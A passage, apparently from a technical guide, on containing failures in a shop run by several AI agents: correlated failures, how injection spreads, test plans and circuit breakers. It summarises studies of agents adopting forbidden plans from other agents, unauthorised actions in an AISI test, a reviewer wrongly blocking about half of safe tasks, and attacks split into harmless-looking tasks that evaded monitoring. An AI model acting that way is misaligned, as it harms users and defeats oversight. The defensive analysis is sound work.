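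The table can also help rank repairs. Going back to templates would save about $700 a year at *b* = 0.1 and $6,000 at *b* = 1. Halving *p* would reduce every part of the loss. The shop should use a separate value of *p* for each component, since Refunds reads three short fields and is probably harder to mislead than Support.

### Why more reviewers stop helping

The same formula shows what the shop gains from extra reviewers. If harm requires *n* components to fail, its probability is approximately

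*bp* + ((1 − *b*)*p*)ⁿ

With *b* = 0.1, this gives 0.00232 for two components, 0.00201 for three and 0.00200 for four. Each added component shrinks the second term, but the first stays at *bp* = 0.002. If failures were independent, three components would fail together with probability 0.000008.

One check that fails for unrelated reasons does better than any number of reviewers on the same model if it misses a smaller share of the failures than *b*. For example, if ordinary code independently misses 5% of the false refunds that a misled component requests, the chance that one gets through is 0.02 × 0.05 = 0.001, half the lowest chance that extra reviewers could reach.

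Ghanem and Al-Bander (2026), in *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?*, apply this reasoning to AI systems that audit other AI systems. They assume that each system misses 10% of faults, with *b* = 0.90 for an auditor from the same model family and 0.46 for one from another vendor. The same-family auditor then catches 9.9% of the faults that the first system missed, and the other vendor's auditor catches 50.9%. These percentages follow from the assumed values and aren't measurements. They also note that the safety standard IEC 61508 gives an expected range for *b* of about 0.005 to 0.05 for diverse programmable electronics. In the shop, *b* = 0.05 would give an expected loss of $1,148, and *b* = 0.90 would give $6,141.

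The code that combines the components' decisions can fail as well. If it fails with probability *v*, the chance of harm becomes

*v* + (1 − *v*) × (chance that all the components fail)

Suppose large refunds need two approvals and a bug releases the money without them in 0.1% of cases. With *b* = 0.1, the chance of a wrong payment rises from 0.0023 to 0.0033, and adding more reviewers cannot bring it below 0.001.

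Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *More Agents, More Reliable?*, worked through such a case with real models. Three models each read official web pages about nine chemicals ten times and reported the hazards listed there. Ordinary code kept each hazard that a majority reported. On chemicals with several hazards, GPT-5-mini made no mistakes in 70 runs, Gemini 2.5 Flash made 7 in 69, and a small Qwen model made 30 in 70.

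From these results, Tunctürk and colleagues estimated that the vote would fail on 3.6–6.2% of requests, compared with 0.05–3.6% for GPT-5-mini alone. Voting protected against the weakest model but didn't clearly beat the best one. They had no estimate of the common-cause share, so they tried five values from 0 to 1. Even the highest raised the upper figure only to 7.2%, because they applied the share to the best model's failures, and that model hadn't failed. The estimate rose more, to 8.3–10.8%, when they assumed that the voting code failed on 5% of requests.

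The estimate was probably pessimistic, since the actual vote failed in only one of 90 runs. In that run, a server error removed Gemini's answer. With two models left, the code kept a hazard only if both reported it, and one didn't. The formula didn't cover this fallback. The shop's payment code also needs a rule for when one of the two components that approve large refunds is unavailable. It should wait or send the request to a clerk.

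### Why published agreement rates are not *b*

Studies that compare models' errors don't give a value for *b*. For example, Kim, Garg and colleagues found 42% and 60% agreement on wrong answers, but neither figure is the share of failures that have a common cause.

Suppose two models are each wrong on 2% of questions and their errors are independent, so both are wrong on 0.04%. If they pick the same wrong answer in 60% of those cases, perhaps because there are few options, the published agreement rate is 60% even though *b* is zero. That rate covers only the questions both models got wrong, but the shop needs to know how often one model fails when the other does.

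The correlation between two models' errors looks more suitable. In the beta-factor model it is close to *b* when failures are rare. But Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proved that correlations between pairs can't determine how often a whole group fails. A small example with models A, B and C and four questions shows why:

| Question | Wrong in the first group | Wrong in the second group |
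|---|---|---|
| 1 | A and B | A, B and C |
| 2 | A and C | A |
| 3 | B and C | B |
| 4 | Nobody | C |

In both groups, each model is wrong on two questions and each pair is wrong together on one, so the pairwise correlations are identical. Yet the models in the first group are never all wrong on the same question, while those in the second are all wrong on a quarter of the questions.

Chen also tested 67 models on 330 mathematics problems. All of them failed on 17 problems (5.2%), so no vote among them could have answered those correctly. A standard statistical model fitted to the correlation between each pair of models predicted a rate of 2.3%. With only 17 such problems, the true rate could be anywhere from 3% to 8%, but even 3% is above the prediction.

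The beta-factor model can also overstate how often all reviewers fail together. Ghanem and Al-Bander derived the 0.46 for different vendors from a panel of nine judges that was worth about two independent votes, and they point out that this is the largest value the correlation allows. If faults vary in difficulty but no cause defeats every reviewer, the same correlation fits *b* = 0. All nine reviewers would then miss 0.94% of faults, compared with 4.64% in the beta-factor model, and adding reviewers would keep lowering that rate. To tell the two explanations apart, researchers need to record how often three or more reviewers fail together.

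The shop should therefore try a range of values for *b*, probably a different range for each cause. An injection that works on the learned model and reaches every component could push *b* close to 1, while ordinary misreadings of customers' mail might overlap much less. A short record of past failures would leave *b* uncertain. If the shop had seen 20 failures and none had a common cause, *b* could still be as high as 14% at the usual 95% confidence level, which would make the expected loss about $1,660.

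### When one misled agent misleads others

A misled component can also spread the fault itself, by passing on a false claim or an attacker's instruction. Epidemiologists describe this kind of process with a reproduction number, the average number of new cases that each case causes:

*R* = contacts × chance of transmission per contact

If an agent writes to four others and has a 20% chance of misleading each one, *R* is 0.8. Each case then causes fewer than one new case on average, and the spread dies out. The expected total, counting the first case, is

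1 + *R* + *R*² + … = 1 / (1 − *R*)

which is five agents for *R* = 0.8. With two more contacts *R* becomes 1.2, and the expected number of new cases grows with every step, although a particular outbreak may still end early by luck. With *R* = 2, the fifth step alone would bring 32 new cases.

These formulas are meant for large systems, such as a company with hundreds of assistants. They assume that there are always more agents to mislead, so they don't suit the shop's four components, where the table of losses is more useful.

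#### Time, messages and mixed groups

The number of contacts has to cover the whole time that an agent stays misled. To calculate it, *Collective Loss of Control in LLM Agent Systems* (Wu, Ying and colleagues, 2026) divides the rate at which the agent hands work to others by the rate at which misled agents recover or staff isolate them. An agent that hands work to ten others a day and stays misled for half a day has five contacts. If staff find it twice as fast, *R* halves.

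Wu and colleagues also measured how readily agents adopt a harmful plan. In 20 technical and administrative scenarios, a model was told to continue unfinished work in which another agent had already prepared a forbidden action. The four models in the main test carried out the action in 40–95% of cases, although they did harm in at most 5% of ordinary tasks. Three of them were at least 30 percentage points more likely to do harm this way than when asked directly. If the chance of transmission were 40%, three contacts would bring *R* above 1. But the experiment didn't test whether the second agent would pass the plan to a third, so Wu and colleagues warn against estimating *R* from it.

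Recovery can also appear directly in the equation. Ma, Yang and Zhang (2026), in *Catching the Infection Before It Spreads*, study agents that pass harmful images to each other in conversation. In each round, the agents form random pairs, and only the one answering can catch the image. If *x* is the infected share, *q* the chance of transmission and *c* the chance that an infected agent recovers, the share in the next round is

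*x* + ½*qx*(1 − *x*) − *cx*

A small outbreak grows if *q* is more than twice *c*, and it stops growing when *x* reaches 1 − 2*c*/*q*. With *q* = 0.3 and *c* = 0.1, that is a third of the agents, and raising *c* to 0.15 would end the outbreak. The equation assumes a large population in which any agent may meet any other, but most companies' agents work with the same few others every day.

Removing connections between agents may not help if the same messages go elsewhere. *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* (2026) assumes that each misled agent has a fixed number of chances to pass on an error, and that all agents are equally susceptible. It proves that *R* then equals the number of chances multiplied by the probability of transmission at each one, whatever the layout of the network. Ten messages with a 5% probability each give *R* = 0.5, whether they go to two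 agents or ten. Limiting messages therefore controls *R* more reliably than limiting recipients. The layout can still affect how large a particular outbreak gets and how long it lasts.

Where agents differ, a designer has to consider the loops between groups. Suppose each misled support agent misleads on average 0.5 other support agents and 0.6 order agents, and each misled order agent misleads 0.5 order agents and 0.6 support agents. Every one of these numbers is below 1, but each case causes 1.1 new ones, so the fault spreads. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) gives the general condition for two groups. If *a* and *d* are the rates within the groups, both below 1, and *f* and *g* the rates between them, the fault spreads when

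*fg* > (1 − *a*)(1 − *d*)

In the example, the fault spreads because 0.36 is more than 0.25. Reducing both rates between the groups to 0.4 would stop the spread, since their product, 0.16, is less than 0.25. The designer can end an outbreak by weakening the loop enough, without closing every channel. Ending an outbreak is a weaker goal than containment, because the first few misled agents can still do expensive damage. The rates in both the paper and the shop example are invented.

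#### Projections and simulations

Projections of how far an attack will spread depend heavily on their assumptions. *AgentWorm* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) multiplied its attack's success rates by an assumed five contacts per cycle, which gave *R* between 2.0 and 4.2. It then projected the spread through 40,000 agents. When staff cleaned 5% of infected agents in each cycle, about 95% of all agents ended up infected, even with the most resistant model. When staff cleaned half of them in each cycle, the figure was still 37–58%, depending on the model. But the paper didn't measure the contact rate or the cleaning rate, and its network treats all agents as equally connected.

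Simulations that follow individual agents show slower spread. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, which simulated groups of 30 assistants, each early case infected 1.3 to 2.1 others, and *R* fell below 1 as uninfected assistants ran out. Infections rose roughly linearly, by about one every two time steps, because assistants seldom came across an infected file.

Equations of this kind can describe small teams only roughly. *From Spark to Fire* (2026) fitted one to records of attacks on teams of agents with different layouts. The mean squared error was 0.029, so the predicted share of infected agents was typically off by about 17 percentage points. Forecasting a new attack would be harder than fitting past ones.

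An average can also hide which assistants and files spread the most infections. In *Share-Borne AI Virus*, 53% of infected assistants infected nobody, while the most infectious fifth caused 69% of the transmissions. One widely read file led to 22 of the 30 infections in its run, some of them through other assistants, and was still infecting new readers 41 time steps after an assistant wrote it. A company that can't screen every file should therefore screen the most widely read ones first.

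## Harm that no single component can see

The shop can also lose money when nobody has misled a component and nothing has broken. On Monday, a customer asks to change the delivery address for a $400 coffee machine. The parcel hasn't left yet, so Orders makes the change. The courier leaves it on the doorstep on Wednesday without a signature, and on Friday the customer reports it missing. The customer's token covers the order, the shop did receive $400, and nobody signed for the parcel, so Refunds returns the money. Notices sends the standard confirmation, and the customer ends up with both the machine and the $400.

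Every component followed its rules and acted sensibly on the facts it had. People move house, couriers lose parcels, and occasionally both happen to the same order. The fraud becomes obvious only if, say, twelve accounts do this in a month and all twelve parcels go to one address. Orders doesn't have access to the refunds, and Refunds doesn't have access to the addresses. The losses total $4,800 over the month, so they stay well below the daily ceiling. Banning certain combinations of actions within a session doesn't help either, because the address change and the refund are four days apart. The original single agent might have missed the fraud too, but it had access to both records.

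### Safe parts and an unsafe whole

An AWS outage in October 2025 shows the same pattern in ordinary programs. *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes how AWS maintains the list of network addresses at which customers reach its DynamoDB database. A planner writes new lists, and three identical installers put them into use. Each installer checks once, before it starts, that its list is newer than the current one.

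On 19 October one installer ran into long delays while another installed a much newer list and began its clean-up, which deletes very old lists. The slow installer's check was out of date by then, so it overwrote the new list with its old one. The clean-up deleted that old list, which was now in use, leaving the database with no addresses. Customers had trouble reaching it for almost three hours, and engineers had to repair the records by hand. Each program did what it was programmed to do. AWS calls the cause a latent race condition, a defect that appears only when events happen in an unlucky order.

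*Safety is Non-Compositional* (2026) proves that two agents can reach a forbidden goal together even if neither can reach it alone. The smallest example has three capabilities, where having both of the first two gives access to the third. A diagram that links capabilities in pairs can't represent this, because neither of the first two gives access to the third by itself.

*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) argues that approving agents one at a time doesn't solve the problem. Suppose agents A and B are harmful only together, and so are C and D, while A is safe with D and C is safe with B. A list of approved agents that permits the safe pairs must include all four, so it also permits the harmful pairs. These proofs show that such combinations are possible, but not that they are common.

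### Teams in which nobody checks the result

*Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews and colleagues, 2026) compared teams of agents with single agents on tasks where safety conflicts with cost. In one task, the agents wrote a program to decide which intensive-care patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. The program was supposed to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, because 28 of the 100 patients in the test set had sepsis, and treating the required 27 at $4,000 each would cost $108,000, more than the total budget of $100,000. In the other main task, the agents wrote a program to recommend news articles, and the most popular articles were mostly misinformation.

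Each team had a manager, which divided the work into eight parts, and eight coders, which couldn't message each other. All nine ran on the same Claude model as the single agent. On the sepsis task, a team of Claude Mythos Preview agents wrote a program that caught a smaller share of cases than the single agent's program, by 59 percentage points. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.6, but at most 5 for two less capable models. On the news task, the gap was smallest for Mythos Preview, at 3 points, and ranged from 12 to 17 for the others. A designer therefore can't use the capability of a team's model, or the team's results on another task, to predict how safely the team will act.

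Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the gap to diffusion of responsibility, a term from social psychology for people's tendency to act less when others could act instead. The coders tested the finished program less often than a single agent did. When they saw that it missed patients, they were more likely to ignore the problem, explain it away or leave it to another agent. Users often want an agent to stay within its assigned task, and one that goes beyond it can cause harm, but in these teams nobody had the job of checking the work as a whole.

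Three behaviours (testing the program, discovering harm and trying to fix it) statistically accounted for 84% of the gap on the sepsis task, but only 16% on the news task, which was not statistically significant. Diffusion of responsibility is therefore a good explanation of the sepsis result but a weak one of the news result. The researchers observed these behaviours but didn't control them, so even the 84% doesn't prove that they caused the gap.

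They also tried several remedies. A safety lead was a coder responsible for the whole program and allowed to change any file. A safety document was a specification that the manager wrote before dividing the work. The table gives the average change in the safety score, in percentage points, compared with an ordinary team.

| Change | Sepsis | News |
|---|---|---|
| Group chat | +12.5 (not significant) | +4.3 |
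| Safety lead | +26.4 | +1.5 (not significant) |
| Safety document | +15.2 | +5.3 |
| Safety lead and document | +31.8 | +8.5 |
| Single agent instead of a team | +24.1 | +12.4 |

The lead and the document worked most reliably together, and each had uneven results alone. Having agents review each other's work didn't reliably help, even when they had instructions to look for safety problems across the whole system. In a third set of tasks, writing consulting proposals, adding an independent ethics lead raised the ethics score of a team running on Opus 4.1 above the single agent's. All the models came from Anthropic, so other companies' models may respond differently.

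The coders shared one workspace and could have run the complete program at any time, but none of them was assigned to check it. The shop's components have neither the access nor the assignment, so a component given a wider view would also need to be assigned to check the whole.

### One agent for each user

Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen (2026), in *Worse Together*, studied agents that work for different people and compete for something they share. They compared teams, in which each user had an agent and the agents could exchange messages, with one agent serving everybody. The 77 scenarios covered four settings. These are the results for Claude Opus 5:

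| What the users shared | Measure | One agent for everybody | One agent per user |
|---|---|---|---|
| An overnight budget for computing jobs | Value of finished work, as a share of the best possible | 64% | 30% |
| Machines that test code before a release | Value of merged changes, as a share of the best possible | 92% | 81% |
| A full clinic calendar, with facts about each patient spread over several calls | Urgent patients seen in time and displaced patients rebooked | 85% | 70% |
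| A group order or booking | One user's explicit request honoured | About twice as often as the team | – |

Missing information explains only some of the difference. In the clinic, when Opus 5's team failed to get an urgent patient a timely appointment, some agent had all the relevant facts by the end in 80% of cases. With group orders, timing mattered more. The user's request nearly always reached the agent that placed the order, but that agent often hadn't read it before ordering. In the computing setting, agents participated less as teams grew. The share of GPT-5.6-sol agents that did anything fell from 82% in teams of four to 25% in teams of sixteen.

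The remedies worked only in particular settings. Appointing a lead improved the Claude teams that shared a computing budget, even when the lead could only give advice. For group orders, letting only a lead check out did about as well as rerunning the failed cases unchanged. Blocking checkout until the agent had read its messages did much better. With that rule, 73% of Opus 5's failed cases succeeded, compared with 46% on a plain rerun. In the clinic, three added instructions raised the Opus 5 team's score from 71% to 95%, compared with 84% for the single agent without them.

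The shop's components all work for the same owner, so they have less reason to compete. But if five cells shared one refund limit, a cell that paid many small claims in the morning could leave nothing for an urgent claim in the afternoon.

Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) reports a similar loss among agents with a common goal. Groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two job candidates. The facts they all knew favoured the wrong option, but each agent had private facts that pointed to the right one. Groups using the best model chose correctly about 85% of the time, and groups using the other models did so 17–36% of the time. A single agent with all the facts was right nearly every time.

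Showing every agent the same facts can create a different problem, because the agents may all make the same choice. In *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026), nine identical agents learned that one of two services was working again. In one set of 24 runs, all nine went to that service every time and left the other idle. They finished six jobs each time, two fewer than if somebody had divided the agents between the services.

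### Harmless steps that add up to a vulnerability

Attackers can exploit the fact that each component sees only part of a task. *MOSAIC-Bench* (Steinberg and Gal, 2026) tested whether coding agents would build a security flaw if the work arrived as three routine-looking tickets, none of which mentioned the flaw. Across 199 such sets, nine agents produced exploitable code in 53–86% of cases and refused only twice. When the researchers asked four of the agents for the flaw directly, at most about 20% of the results were vulnerable. The researchers had selected the sets for looking innocent, so these rates don't show how often ordinary tickets cause flaws.

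Each agent normally saw one ticket at a time. Letting it remember all three closed only about half of the gap between split and direct requests. Reviewer agents that saw the combined changes still approved an average of 25% of the vulnerable ones. Five reviewers did better when told to think like an attacker, missing between 3% and 18%. As with the sepsis teams, seeing the whole helped much more when the agent was also told to look for harm.

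Anderson's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (2026) describes a real case in which a hacking group used Claude to split an espionage campaign into tasks that looked harmless, then gave them to other Claude agents. Anthropic's monitoring failed to recognise the parts as one attack.

### The price of seeing everything

The simplest remedy for the shop is to share one more fact. Orders could send the code in front of Refunds a yes or no on whether the customer changed the address after buying. That would catch a single suspicious order without revealing any address. But detecting that twelve accounts use the same address requires combining records from many orders.

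| Remedy | What it can catch | What it can do | What it adds to the blast radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read-only record | Whatever a person later looks for | Nothing | A leak would reveal the combined data |
| Rule engine | Patterns that somebody foresaw | Hold a payment for a clerk | A bad rule could block honest refunds |
| Agent with a full view | Also patterns that nobody foresaw | Whatever its permissions allow | An attacker who misleads it could use its data and permissions |

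A read-only record is a log that the components can't read or edit. Ordinary code would record each request and its result there. Support sends both the address change and the refund request, so a log of its outgoing messages would already contain the pattern. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) likewise calls the record of the agent that assigns work the natural place to watch, since the other agents may each see only a harmless fragment.

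The log would hold names, addresses and purchases that the division had kept apart. The shop can reduce this risk by replacing each address with a code from a keyed hash, a calculation that always turns the same text into the same code. Someone who guesses an address can't check it against the code without a secret key, which the shop would store elsewhere. Investigators could still see that twelve parcels went to one place. But "Flat 2" and "Apartment 2" would produce different codes unless a program first put addresses into a standard form.

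Even a complete log may not show that any one component was at fault. Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* that harm can come from many reasonable actions, none of them decisive. They advise organisations to decide in advance who is accountable for the outcome. In the shop, one named person should be accountable for all refund losses, whichever component made the payment.

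They also describe a public experiment in 2025 in which agents treated a shared record as proof. OpenAI's o3 invented a list of 93 contacts, and another agent created an empty file with the list's name. Four agents then spent four days looking for the contacts, although people repeatedly told them that the list didn't exist. This is a good reason to let people and ordinary code, but not the four components, read the shop's record.

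A rule engine is ordinary code that checks the combined history before a payment goes out. For example, it could send a clerk every "missing" claim on an order with a changed address. If the shop ships 10,000 orders a month, customers change the address on 3% of them and report 1% missing, chance alone would produce

10,000 × 0.03 × 0.01 = 3

such claims a month. The true number would probably be higher, since a mistyped new address can cause a real loss, but a clerk could easily handle ten. The engine has to check immediately before payment, because an earlier check can go out of date, as it did at AWS. A thief who works out the rule can still avoid it, perhaps by asking the courier to redirect the parcel instead.

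An agent that could read every record might notice that too. But if it could also send mail, it could leak the customer list, and if it could give orders to the other four, the shop would be back to an agentic monolith.

Srinivasan and colleagues gave their safety lead broad authority, which suggests that an overseer may need some power. When they only told coders to report concerns to the manager, the sepsis teams didn't reliably improve. But that arrangement depended on the coders noticing a problem, while the shop's overseer would look for problems itself. The advisory leads helped share a computing budget, which is also some evidence that an overseer can be useful without controlling the tools. The shop could therefore let its overseer read structured records instead of mail, and allow it only to hold a payment and alert a clerk. An attacker who misled the overseer could delay honest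 refunds or hide dishonest ones, but couldn't use it to pay anyone.

Sharing more information doesn't always produce better results. *CalBench* (Zou, Yao and colleagues, 2026) had agents arrange meetings while keeping their users' calendars private. When some appointments were more disruptive to move than others, GPT-5.4 Mini revealed little and caused the most avoidable disruption, while Llama 4 Maverick revealed even less, caused the least disruption, and scheduled about as many meetings. Which information an agent reveals may matter more than how much, so the shop should start with the rule engine and a few well-chosen fields. The agent is worth its risk only if the shop keeps having losses that no rule explains.

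### Components that belong to different organisations

If a thief redirects the parcel through the courier, the shop may have no record of the change. The courier's agents keep their own logs, and the shop can't require them to share an address history. *Pandora's Toolbox* notes that a monitor could in principle read every agent's context, but the agents may belong to different parties. Paliskara and colleagues warn that people whose agents meet in a shared workspace can't assume anyone has appointed a lead.

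Words can also change meaning between organisations. The courier may record a parcel as "delivered" when it reaches a collection point, while the shop uses the word to mean that the customer has the parcel. A message can then pass every format check and still lead Refunds to the wrong decision. Bounded contexts address this problem, but between organisations neither side can fix the translation alone.

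Mistakes are also harder to reverse. The shop can cancel its own order, but it can't make a supplier take back goods or a courier delete an address it has already received. Reid and colleagues suggest that partners agree on the meaning of important terms and add a waiting period before a transaction becomes final. They also recommend that each organisation sign its records of what its agents did, so that investigators can combine the records later. Signing would at least commit the courier to its account of the delivery.

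Partners can detect a fraud that affects them all without pooling all their data. Reid and colleagues cite a 2025 trial by the payment network Swift, in which 13 banks improved fraud detection by sharing patterns instead of customers' records. Similarly, the courier could tell the shop that someone had redirected a parcel but withhold the new address. The shop would still depend on the courier to report this accurately, and the customer may be using an agent that neither company controls.

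## Testing the boundaries and responding when one fails

The shop can test its own agents but not the courier's. Mehta and Agarwal designed Microsoft's repair agent assuming that it would eventually do the wrong thing, whether or not anyone attacked it. Testers can start from the same assumption when they check containment. They act as if a component has already been misled, rather than trying to mislead it, and see what the rest of the system allows. They need a full copy of the shop, with invented customers and a simulated payment provider, so that a failed test does no real harm.

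### The test plan

The tests are ordered roughly from the narrowest fault to the widest. If one misled component can exceed its limits, the shop should fix that before moving on to the later tests.

| Test | The shop passes if | A failure refutes the assumption that |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Replace one component's output with a harmful action | Nothing happens that the permission table forbids | Ordinary code enforces the boundaries, and the interfaces are narrow |
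| 2. Replace all four components' outputs at once | The loss stays within the calculated $37,000, and no customer list leaves | The boundaries hold even when the components fail together |
| 3. Corrupt a shared store | Only the store's owner acts on a false note, and payments stop if the limits file is wrong | The components share little state |
| 4. Cut off the model provider | The shop loses no request, pays none twice and approves none by default | The shop can cope with losing something that every component needs |
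| 5. Install a new model version | Tests 1 to 3 still pass, and ordinary work stays within limits set beforehand | No boundary depends on how the model behaves |

The first test uses Muruaga's method of inserting the attacker's call. The testers insert a harmful output from Support to test the message filter, and one from Refunds to test the enforcement point in front of the payment provider. Because Refunds accepts only three fields, they can cover its inputs thoroughly. They might combine the six reason codes with five amounts (one cent, the price paid, one cent more than the price paid, $500 and $500.01) and four kinds of order (the customer's own, another customer's, one already refunded and one that doesn't exist). A program can send the resulting 120 requests in minutes.

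Some harmful requests will get through, such as a $40 refund on a kettle that arrived intact. The testers should record these as losses the shop has accepted and check that they count toward the daily ceiling. They should also send honest requests, because otherwise an enforcement point that refused everything would pass the tests.

The second test simulates a fault in the shared model. Muruaga assumes as a baseline that an attacker controls only one component, and results obtained that way are weak evidence about failures with a common cause. When the testers replace only Support's output, the other three models behave normally and may catch the harm. Suppose Notices writes its own replies from Support's free text. Its healthy model might refuse to mail out other customers' records, and the shop would then pass the first test. Once the testers replace both outputs, the records are sent.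 The testers have to choose harmful outputs that work together, because four unrelated bad actions would seldom cause a leak.

Replacing every output shows what a common fault could do but not how likely one is. To estimate the likelihood, testers have to send the same attacks to the model in each component and record which models follow each one. If Support and Refunds each fail on 2 of 100 attacks, those may be the same two attacks or four different ones. Testing the components separately with different attacks can't show which, so it can't show what share of the failures have a common cause.

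For the third test, the testers plant a false promise containing an unusual code word in one customer's notes, then search the other components' prompts and outputs for it. A summary might drop the code word but keep the promise, so they should also compare the system's decisions with those of an uncorrupted copy. They should test the limits file in three states: missing, unreadable, and plausible but wrong, such as a daily ceiling of $50,000 instead of $5,000. The last is the hardest to catch because it passes every format check. A fixed maximum in the enforcement point's own code would stop it.

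In the fourth test, the gateway blocks all calls to the provider for an hour, then lets them through very slowly, which can be harder to handle than a clean failure. Ordinary code should acknowledge customers' mail, queue their requests and send urgent ones to a clerk. If one of the two components that approve large refunds is missing, the payment has to wait. Providers can also withdraw a model on purpose. Kahn reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time* (2026) that OpenAI stopped running its most capable models after a security incident in September, until it had strengthened its systems. The incident involved a model under test, but a provider could also suspend a model that the shop uses.

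A new model version shouldn't change which inserted actions go through. If it does, the system was relying on the old model for a check that ordinary code should have made. Other behaviour may legitimately change, so testers replay past cases and compare how often each version pays, refuses or asks for help. They should first run the old version twice to measure how much its results vary without a change of model. In the pipeline that Safin and colleagues tested, the reviewing agent wrongly blocked 59.3% of safe tasks in one set of runs and 49.1% in another, although the only difference was an authorisation step that came after the review and couldn't have affected it.

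### Misled agents and harmful actions

A test can count how often a component obeys an attacker or how often a harmful action occurs. Both rates can be low, but for different reasons. Safin and colleagues' main attack bypassed the reviewer every time, yet the policy check let no harmful action through. A team that measured only the reviewer would have concluded that the system had no defence.

The opposite mistake is more dangerous. Suppose attackers send the shop 2,000 messages in a year and Support obeys 1% of them. If nothing checks its requests, 20 harmful actions result. If Support obeyed every message but the checks missed only one harmful request in 1,000, there would be two. The 1% also depends on the current model, prompt and attacks, any of which may change, while the checks stay the same until an engineer edits them.

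A low rate of misled agents still helps. It means fewer false requests that fit every rule, which no check will catch, and fewer false alarms for clerks to investigate. The shop should therefore report both rates, along with the share of honest requests it completes.

### What a clean run of tests supports

Suppose a harmful action gets through with probability *p* in each trial. The chance of seeing none in *n* independent trials is

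(1 − *p*)ⁿ ≈ e^(−*np*)

which falls to 5% when *np* is about 3. So if *n* trials produce no failures, the testers can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about

3 / *n*

Three hundred trials without a successful attack support a claim that the success rate is below 1%, and a claim that it is below 0.1% needs 3,000. Even 1% may be too high, because a shop that received 50 attacks a week would then suffer a successful one about every two weeks. One successful attack in 300 trials raises the upper bound on the rate to about 1.6%. If engineers then repair the fault, the count starts again, because the earlier trials tested different code.

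The rule requires independent trials, and repeating one attack doesn't provide them. If ordinary code decides the outcome, the same request will get the same answer 300 times, so the testers have learned about only one request. A learned model's answers vary, but an attack that fails once will probably fail again. Suppose the testers try 30 attacks ten times each, and the outcomes for any one attack have a correlation of 0.5. Under the formula for counting independent votes on a panel of judges, ten repeats count as about 1.8 independent trials. The 300 trials then count as about 55, and the bound rises from 1% to about 5.5%.

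Safin and colleagues ran 24 unsafe tasks with three random seeds each, for 72 trials of each attack. Treating all 72 trials as independent would give a bound of 4.2%, but counting only the distinct tasks gives 12.5%. The 12.5% bound is more appropriate here because the rate of harmful actions was identical for all three seeds, and Safin and colleagues note that trials sharing the same tasks aren't independent.

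Trials can also affect each other directly. *Incident Report* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), covers 122 runs of a cyber security test. In 10 of them, agents took unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. Most of the actions were part of one agent's sustained effort, and later agents found and used material it had left behind, so we can't conclude that each run had an 8% chance of such behaviour. The shop should reset its test copy after every trial.

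The bound is even less useful against an attacker who adapts, because it covers only attacks like those in the test, which were chosen in advance. A real attacker can watch what the shop refuses and try something else. If 1% of an attacker's ideas work, 100 attempts have a 63% chance of producing at least one success, which the attacker can then reuse. Some testers should therefore see the refusals and change their approach, and they should report how long they tried. Inserting harmful outputs avoids part of the problem, because it covers every wording that could lead to the same output. The $5,000 ceiling holds however ingenious the attacker is, as long as the code that enforces it is correct.

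### Circuit breakers and bulkheads

Tests before release can't find every fault, so the running system also needs ways to limit the damage a fault does. Engineers have long used two such methods in ordinary services, and both suit the shop.

A circuit breaker is code that sits between a caller and a service and counts failed calls. After too many, perhaps five in a minute, it opens and refuses further calls immediately. The caller no longer wastes time waiting, and the service gets a chance to recover. After a pause, the breaker lets one call through and closes again if that call succeeds. With a breaker, Refunds could queue its requests during an outage at the payment provider instead of retrying each one.

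A standard breaker won't react to a misled component, because that component's calls succeed. The shop also needs breakers that count actions. If it normally refunds $3,000 over a 12-hour day, or about $250 an hour, a breaker could stop payments once they reach $750 in an hour. A thief who moved quickly would then get at most $750 instead of $5,000. The daily ceiling has to remain, because a thief could still take money slowly enough to stay below the hourly limit.

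Repeated action on the same task is another warning sign. In TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026), the engineer Sudhakavya Bodapati Venkata warns that an agent can make one wrong decision and then compound the mistake by continuing to act on it. If Orders has changed the same order three times in an hour, a clerk should review it before a fourth change. This kind of breaker should stay open until a person resets it, since a misled component won't recover just because time has passed. However, an attacker can trip the breaker deliberately to delay honest refunds. A separate breaker for each cell would limit the disruption.

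In software, a bulkhead limits a component to a fixed share of a resource. The name comes from the walls that divide a ship's hull so that one leak doesn't flood all of it. For example, if the gateway can handle 100 calls to the learned model at once and Support may use at most 60, a surge of mail still leaves at least 40 for the other three components, so they can keep working. Cells apply the same idea to groups of customers. Bulkheads don't stop a false note or a fraudulent request, because these use hardly any resources.

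### Updating the model and falling back

Many providers let customers name an exact model version in each request, and the shop should do so, because asking for "the latest" lets the provider decide when the model changes. When a new version arrives, the shop can first give it copies of real requests and record its decisions without carrying them out. If the results look acceptable, the shop can switch one of the five cells to the new version, then the rest.

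The 3/*n* rule gives a minimum for how long to wait. If each cell handles 50 refund requests a day, the first cell needs six days to reach 300. If staff check all 300 decisions and find no serious errors, that supports only a serious error rate below 1%. They have to check every decision because a wrong refund causes no error message. In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab says the hosting company Railway uses a set of real cases to test its own agent continuously for unwanted changes. The shop could build a similar set from past refunds that a clerk has checked.

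The old version, with the prompts written for it, should stay ready as a fallback. Returning to it restores the old behaviour, including the old mistakes, but doesn't remove what the new version wrote. If the new version added false notes to customers' files, the old one will read them. The old version also won't help if both versions come from the same provider and that provider is down.

The shop needs a second provider's model for outages. Switching to it keeps the service running if the second provider is still up and the shop has spare capacity there, but the second model may differ in its decisions and in how well it resists attack. It may also share some of the first model's mistakes, and it will read the same customer mail and notes. An attacker who knows that the backup is weaker could try to force the switch, for example by sending enough mail to use up the shop's quota with the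 first provider.

The permission table and the message filter apply to either model. The shop could also lower the daily ceiling to $1,000 while the backup is running and send everything above that to clerks. If a breaker opens because Refunds is behaving strangely, switching models automatically would be a mistake, because the cause may be in the data. Staff should find the cause before anything resumes.

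### How long it takes to stop an agent

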